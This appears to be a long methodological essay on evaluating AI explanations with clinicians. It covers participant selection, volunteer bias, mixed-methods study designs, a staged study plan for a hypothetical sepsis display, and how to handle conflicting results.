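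Medical students have formal knowledge but little practice, so they are reasonable stand-ins for new doctors but a poor guide to what consultants will do. They may also treat a study as an exam and read every label on the sepsis display, which a tired doctor might not do.

Lay people are the right participants if an explanation is meant for patients. For *GANterfactual*, Mertes and colleagues (2022) recruited 118 people through an online work platform, only eight with experience in health care. They saw chest X-rays with one of three kinds of explanation and predicted whether an AI would diagnose pneumonia. The researchers deliberately included equal numbers of right and wrong AI decisions. They wanted a method that people without medical training could follow, and argued that such people should be able to understand diagnoses that concern them.

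Their design also shows why the results don't transfer to doctors. Before the experiment, participants had to pass a quiz with questions such as which part of the body was marked in a picture. People with that level of knowledge can learn which patches on an X-ray lead the AI to predict pneumonia, but they can't point out that a patch is really a chest drain. The researchers also removed negative values from two of the explanations because those values had confused people in a pilot study. If a developer piloted the sepsis display on lay people and removed negative values for the same reason, doctors wouldn't see that a normal temperature lowered the predicted risk.

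Lay people may also prefer different explanations than clinicians do. Gombolay's team tested 284 members of the public and 81 neurology clinicians, and the clinicians rated decision trees as more explainable than the public did.

### Clinicians who helped to build the system

Clinicians who helped design a display already know what it is supposed to mean, so they are unlikely to misread it. They may also want the project to succeed. Anjara and colleagues therefore excluded an oncologist who had helped develop their relapse model.

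People from the project developing an AI system can be useful participants if researchers keep their answers separate from those of clinicians. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (2025) reports on workshops that included such technical experts, and it labels each speaker so readers can tell them apart. Under the theme of explainability, two of these experts say that such systems should be explainable. A clinician asks for standard figures so that doctors who aren't neurologists don't have to interpret a different explanation each time. The clinician's remark is evidence of what users need, while the experts' remarks mainly describe what the project already intended to do.

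### Clinicians simulated by language models

Researchers can also ask a language model to answer as if it were an intensive care nurse on a night shift. This is tempting because the model could produce 1,000 interviews in an afternoon, while many studies in this field have 10 clinicians or fewer.

Researchers run these studies to find mistakes they didn't expect, so a simulation would be useful only if it made the same mistakes as real clinicians, about as often. One of the German cardiologists did not know what a SHAP value was. Language models learn from large amounts of text about machine learning, so a simulated cardiologist may be far too well informed. The 1,000 interviews would also share one model's errors, much as repeated answers from one clinician share that clinician's habits.

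Researchers could test simulated clinicians against a study of real clinicians that was unpublished when the model was trained. If the simulated clinicians misread a new table of hypothetical blood values about as often as the real ones, and in the same ways, they might be useful for choosing between drafts of that kind of table. Without such a check, it is safer to use them only to try out an interview guide or find confusing questions before real clinicians see them.

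### Volunteers

Clinicians who volunteer for a study of AI tend to be more interested in AI than their colleagues. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors, of whom 30 are enthusiastic about AI and 70 are not. If 60% of the enthusiasts volunteer and 10% of the others do, the study will have 18 enthusiasts and 7 others. Now suppose that 90% of enthusiasts and 40% of the others would call the sepsis display useful. In the whole hospital, 55% of doctors would call it useful, but in the study 76% would.

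This bias probably distorts ratings more than decisions. In the X-ray experiment, doctors with a more positive attitude to AI rated the advice more highly but were no more accurate. One study in the 2025 review also found no link between attitude and performance. Another found that people who are generally easy to satisfy were more satisfied with the explanations, so a volunteer's temperament can affect questionnaire scores. The bias can still affect decision tests, because volunteers may also know more about AI than other clinicians.

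The sonographers in the ultrasound study rated their comfort with using machine learning in their work at an average of 4.3 out of 5 before the study and 3.5 after it. They may have been keen at first, but they were still open to a less favourable view.

Researchers can reduce volunteer bias by holding sessions in paid working time, so that clinicians give up less of their own time. The one-question form that helps with low survey response rates also helps here. If it shows that those who decline are much more sceptical about AI than those who accept, readers will at least know which way the ratings are likely to be biased.

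### One department

Colleagues share training and habits. If a consultant taught the whole unit last month that lactate is a marker of severity, everyone there might read the +12 correctly, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the display is safe elsewhere.

Preferences can also vary between departments. In her thesis, Orlowska found that infectious disease clinicians preferred SHAP, whereas emergency clinicians liked both SHAP and another method, Araucana. In the dementia study by Singh and colleagues, neurologists valued simple explanations about groups of patients, with no more than three to five key facts, partly for discussing cases with other clinical experts, while radiologists preferred written summaries. A developer who interviewed only one of the specialties in either study would probably have built a display that the other found awkward.

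Researchers sometimes set out to compare users but recruit only one kind. *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) aimed to assess how different user groups respond to explanations, but the five people who completed the questionnaire were all Alzheimer's specialists with six to ten years' experience. The paper presents this as a pilot and acknowledges the small sample, but a larger sample of such specialists still would not have shown how family doctors respond.

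### How the wrong participants distort each method

The same poor choice of participants can do different damage depending on the method.

| Method | Participants who could mislead | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud study | Clinicians who helped to design the display | They read it as intended, so researchers hear no misreadings |
| Interview | Senior doctors who no longer work nights | They guess what junior doctors need and leave out problems that occur at three in the morning |
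| Focus group | Doctors only, for a display that nurses will also use | The group settles on a reading that nurses would have challenged |
| Survey | Enthusiastic volunteers | The share who like the explanation is too high |
| Decision test | Specialists who rarely make mistakes | They have little room to improve, so a useful explanation seems to add nothing |

A decision test can also overstate how much an explanation would help the clinicians who do the task every day. This can happen when participants are new to the task and follow the AI because they have little else to go on, and most of its advice is right.

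### What to report about participants

Researchers can't always recruit the ideal participants, but they can give readers enough information to judge how far the results apply. A report should state:

- who will use the system, and how the participants differ from them
- each participant's profession, specialty and years of experience, and how often they make the decision in question
- what they know about AI, preferably from a question with a right answer, and whether they had seen this kind of explanation before
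- how many people the researchers invited, how many took part or dropped out, and what they received for it
- how many departments and hospitals they came from
- whether anyone had helped to build the system or worked with the researchers
- how the researchers checked that people recruited online were clinicians
- the results for each level of experience, with the number of people in each group

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by experience whenever researchers can group participants that way. In small studies, chance alone will produce differences between groups, for example when 12 clinicians are split into three groups of four. The separate results are still worth publishing because a later review can combine them with those of other studies, but researchers shouldn't conclude from four consultants that consultants don't need explanations.

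## How to combine methods in one study, and what to do when they disagree

Doctors could think aloud while looking at a sepsis display, answer questions about it, or use it to treat simulated patients. Each method can reveal something the others miss, so many researchers combine them. The order of the methods determines which mistakes researchers can still correct.

### What each order can correct

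Researchers can start with qualitative work and use it to build their measurements (an exploratory sequential design), or measure first and then use interviews to explain the results (an explanatory sequential design). They can also collect both kinds of data at about the same time and compare the findings, which *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* (2024) calls a convergent design.

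Qualitative work done first can correct the questions a later study asks. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, clinicians often chose to delay parts of the AI's advice, which suggests that the later study should offer delay as an option. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds and found that clinicians mostly wanted help with complicated patients. The researchers therefore chose complicated patients for the next stage, in which 25 doctors in specialist training each thought aloud while working through four cases.

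In the final stage, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 228 critical care physicians, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Physicians could choose to delay a treatment, for example by giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. The researchers also took their questions about the AI's influence from the think-aloud study.

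The experiment then overturned something the earlier work had suggested. The researchers expected less directive advice to leave physicians freer to reason, and so better at coping with the AI's mistakes. But physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made the best possible choice in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who saw a list of treatments to avoid. Always following the recommendation would have produced only 31.8%. Physicians often improved on poor advice by choosing a similar but better treatment, which a simple count of "followed" and "not followed" would have missed. (Without AI they made the best choice 47.1% of the time, and none of the formats differed significantly from that.)

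The weakness of this order is that the think-aloud sessions are over before any surprising numbers come in. The researchers did ask for written comments at the end, and 158 physicians wrote some. Seven said the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those seven had seen the single recommendation. This fits the result, but it comes from only seven people.

Measuring first lets researchers choose whom to interview. *Mixed Methods Research on Family Caregiving for Stroke Survivors*, a 2026 review, describes a study that sorted caregivers by whether their depression had responded to treatment and then explored how the two groups differed. Researchers could do the same with doctors who accepted an AI's mistake and doctors who caught it. But interviews can't make up for a question that the survey left out. If 200 doctors have rated only how clear the sepsis display is, interviews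 may uncover the mistake about lactate, but not how many of the 200 made it. Interviewees also have to explain past decisions, which is where self-reports are least reliable.

Running a think-aloud study and a questionnaire at the same time is quick and can show whether what each participant says matches what they do. But the findings from one method can't be used to improve the other, and if participants think aloud while they fill in the questionnaire, talking may change their answers.

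Studies don't always use the design they claim. *Use of mixed methods research in intervention studies*, a review of programmes to interest young people in science and technology, found that only four of 34 mixed-methods studies explained their design in detail. One of the four called itself sequential although neither part had informed the other. Readers of a study on AI explanations can check whether one part informed the other by looking for questions based on something a clinician said.

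### Are seven properties better than four?

In the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, mixed studies examined almost seven properties of an explanation on average, such as trust or usefulness, compared with about four in quantitative studies. Part of the gap arises because the reviewers counted a study as examining trust if clinicians brought it up in an interview, even if nobody had asked. Such remarks are useful for finding unexpected problems, but they don't measure trust.

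Comparing displays on more properties also raises the risk of finding a false difference. If researchers compare two equally good displays on four unrelated properties, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, they have a 19% chance of finding at least one false difference. With seven properties, the chance is 30%. Ratings of the same display tend to rise and fall together, so the real risk is smaller, but seven ratings also provide much less evidence than seven independent measurements would.

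Mixed-methods studies seem better at connecting properties. Fifteen of the 31 reported a link between two properties, such as case difficulty and confidence, compared with 15 of the 41 quantitative studies. Measuring one important property in two ways and comparing the results is probably most useful. Researchers often skip the comparison even when they have the data, as in one study in the review that recorded how fast clinicians worked and also asked them about their speed.

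Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend listing the relevant properties, finding out which ones researchers can measure without asking anyone, and ranking the rest by importance. If clinicians have five minutes, a 20-question survey is too long. For the sepsis display, I would drop the questions about satisfaction and curiosity before the one about lactate.

### Ten clinicians and 86% agreement

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) combined a survey with think-aloud sessions, and its results are easy to misread. The study used an AI that predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed to go to hospital or could stay at home. The participants were five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors from the hospital in Pavia, Italy, that had treated the patients. They watched a training video and then judged 10 real cases each. The researchers paired each specialist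 with an emergency doctor of similar experience and gave both the same cases, so the study covered 50 patients.

For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations:

- a SHAP chart
- a small decision tree made by a method called AraucanaXAI
- a Bayesian network, which is a model that represents how the patient's features and the outcome depend on each other

The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how understandable it was and how much it helped them decide. They then said whether they agreed with the prediction and which explanation suited the case best. Half of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong, but not which ones.

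SHAP got the best ratings and the Bayesian network the worst, and clinicians chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 58% of cases. But the two clinicians in a pair often rated the same explanation of the same patient quite differently, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three methods. We can therefore learn something about average preferences from the ratings, but little about whether a particular explanation was clear.

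Clinicians agreed with the AI's prediction 86% of the time, with individuals ranging from 70% to 100%. Ud Din and colleagues describe this as 86% compliance "even on deliberately misclassified cases", but the figure covers correct and wrong predictions together. Ten clinicians judged 10 cases each, and half of these 100 judgments were on wrong predictions. If the clinicians accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. If they rejected any correct predictions, they accepted more of the wrong ones, so the rate for wrong predictions is between 72% and 100%.

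That is high, but it doesn't establish over-reliance. The clinicians didn't record their own decision before seeing the AI's, so we can't tell how many would have made the same choice without it. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done with the patient during the pandemic, which in a borderline case may not have been the only reasonable choice. All the wrong predictions came in the second half of the survey, to keep early mistakes from putting clinicians off, so tiredness or trust built up over the first five cases could have affected the result. And because clinicians decided after seeing all three explanations, we can't attribute their decisions to any one of them.

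Two of the ten, an emergency doctor and an infectious disease specialist, thought aloud in Italian while they filled in the survey. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 on each decision tree, and they often skipped the Bayesian network. The emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use, a reason that could not be learned from the ratings. The specialist, who was sceptical of AI, missed face-to-face contact with the patient.

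The recordings also suggest a different interpretation of the 86%. The wrongly predicted cases seemed much harder to classify, and the emergency doctor studied the patient's data for longer in them. Each clinician still agreed with the AI in nine of the 10 cases, and so accepted at least four of the five wrong predictions. But a doctor who was just deferring to the AI would have had little reason to slow down. This is only one doctor, and talking makes timings unreliable, but it is a good reason to doubt that carelessness explains all of the agreement.

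The researchers recommend that future studies record decisions before and after each explanation. I would add a question with a right answer about what the SHAP bars mean, because none of the survey questions tested understanding.

### A plan for the sepsis display

A study of the hypothetical sepsis display could use four stages, each supplying something the next needs. This plan covers only doctors, because nurses would face a different decision, such as whether to call a doctor, and would need their own version.

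| Stage | Doctors | What researchers record | When they stop | Clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud sessions | 10 to 15 | Each misreading, and the session in which it first appeared | After at least 10 sessions, once three in a row add no new misreading, or at 15 | Up to 11 hours |
| Comprehension questions | 5 for a trial run, then 100 | A rating of the display, then answers | At 100, fixed beforehand | 18 hours |
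| Reader study | 200, plus 5 expert judges | The treatment plan and the time taken | At 200, fixed beforehand | 125 hours |
| Interviews | Up to 22 of the 200 | Reasons for following or rejecting a wrong prediction | Once three in a row add no new reason, or at 22 | 11 hours |

Each think-aloud session would take 45 minutes. If several doctors make the same mistake, the developers should change the display and run another round with new doctors, since they don't need to carefully measure a fault they already know how to fix.

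The researchers would then turn the misreadings into answer options, using the doctors' own words where possible, such as "her risk falls by 12 points if we clear the lactate". In the trial run, five doctors would explain their answers, to check that people who choose this option hold that belief. The main group would rate their understanding before seeing the questions, because a hard question can lower a doctor's opinion of the display. The researchers should decide beforehand what result would make them return to the design stage, such as more than 10 of the 100 doctors choosing the answer that would lead them to give a pointless drug.

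In the reader study, each doctor would plan the next six hours of care for 12 patients from a pool of 36, including 12 about whom the model had made a real mistake. Each doctor would see three patients without AI and nine with a prediction, which would be wrong for three of the nine. Half of the doctors would also see the four attributions. Some doctors would see each patient without AI, so the researchers would know which mistakes doctors make unaided. With 100 doctors in each group, the study could probably detect a fall in over-reliance from 50% to about 36%.

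The study should start with a few correct predictions, because doctors would normally meet a mistake after getting used to a tool that works, but the wrong ones should not all come at the end, as they did in Pavia. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

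Someone also has to decide which treatments are good. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, five critical care physicians rated 88 possible treatments without seeing the AI's output, and had to discuss 28 whose ratings were too far apart. The sepsis plan allows five hours for each expert.

The researchers would mainly interview doctors who followed a wrong prediction about a patient whom most colleagues treated correctly without the AI, plus about six who rejected the same prediction. Within a few days, the interviewer would show them the case again and ask what they were thinking when they made their decision, and only then ask what the +12 means. The answers should show which doctors never looked at the attributions, which misread them, and which read them correctly but still found the prediction convincing. The reader study can't be anonymous because the researchers need to contact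 participants again, with their permission.

In total, the plan would need about 325 clinicians and 165 hours of their time. Only the interviewees should take part in more than one stage, because a doctor who has already seen the lactate question will look at the display differently. Recruitment may be harder than you would expect from the hours involved. The 228 physicians in the 2026 experiment came from lists of 1,691, and at that rate finding 200 could take about 1,500 invitations. That project cost about $125,000, of which only about $17,000 went on the $75 payments to participants.

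A hospital with far less money could run the first two stages using under 30 hours of doctors' time. If only 15 doctors are available, the think-aloud sessions alone would be better than a tiny reader study. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues similarly recommend a thorough qualitative study over a quantitative one with a handful of people.

### When the results conflict

*Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) reports conflicting results from a trial of advice on welfare benefits for people over 60 in Newcastle. Questionnaires from 126 people showed almost no effect on their health or social lives, but in 25 interviews, people who had gained money described better food, easier travel and peace of mind.

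The researchers looked for reasons for the disagreement rather than choosing one method's results over the other's. They accepted that the two methods addressed different questions, checked how well they had carried out each one, compared the two samples, and collected more data. They also checked whether the advice had worked as intended and whether both methods had measured the same outcomes. They found that 14% of the people entitled to money had not started receiving it by the first follow-up, and that the questionnaires did not cover staying independent, which mattered a lot to the people interviewed. Both methods showed that physical health had not improved, and nobody had expected it to.

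Interviews can give a more positive or a more negative picture than numerical data. They were more positive in *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service*, a trial that used the same six steps. They were more negative in *'It just wasn’t going to be heard’*, where people with diabetes and health professionals reported in a questionnaire that they had felt comfortable speaking in a joint meeting, but told interviewers afterwards that they had felt uncomfortable. Researchers therefore can't settle a conflict by always trusting one method over the other.

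Suppose 80 of the 100 doctors in the sepsis study say they understand the display, but only 35 answer the lactate question correctly. The researchers should look first at the wrong answers. If most of them are not "12 points", the question itself may be at fault. If most are, the display has misled people, and the high ratings are worrying because doctors who feel sure are unlikely to ask for help. The reader study would then show how much harm the mistake does. If hardly any doctor plans to give a drug to lower lactate, a short warning beside the figure may be enough.

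Now suppose 85 of the 100 answer correctly, but doctors in the reader study make the same decisions with the attributions as without them. This could happen for several reasons:

- Doctors may already treat these patients well without help, which the cases without AI would show.
- The study may be too small. If the confidence interval includes a useful improvement, the researchers have not shown that the explanation is useless.
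- The measure may be too crude, like a record of whether doctors gave antibiotics when the attributions changed how much fluid they gave.
- Doctors may understand the attributions and still find nothing in them that exposes a wrong prediction.
- They may not have looked. People can answer questions about a chart that they would ignore on a night shift, much as some people in Newcastle were entitled to money that had not yet arrived.

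If the first reason is correct, the hospital could reasonably leave the explanation out, since it takes time to read and changes nothing. If doctors understood the attributions but could not spot the mistakes, more training in reading the chart would not help, and the developers need to show different information, such as whether the patient is on adrenaline.

In the opposite conflict, doctors misread the display but make better decisions with it. This doesn't necessarily mean the explanation worked. The chart may have made good predictions look convincing, so doctors followed them more often. Showing some doctors shuffled attributions would test this.
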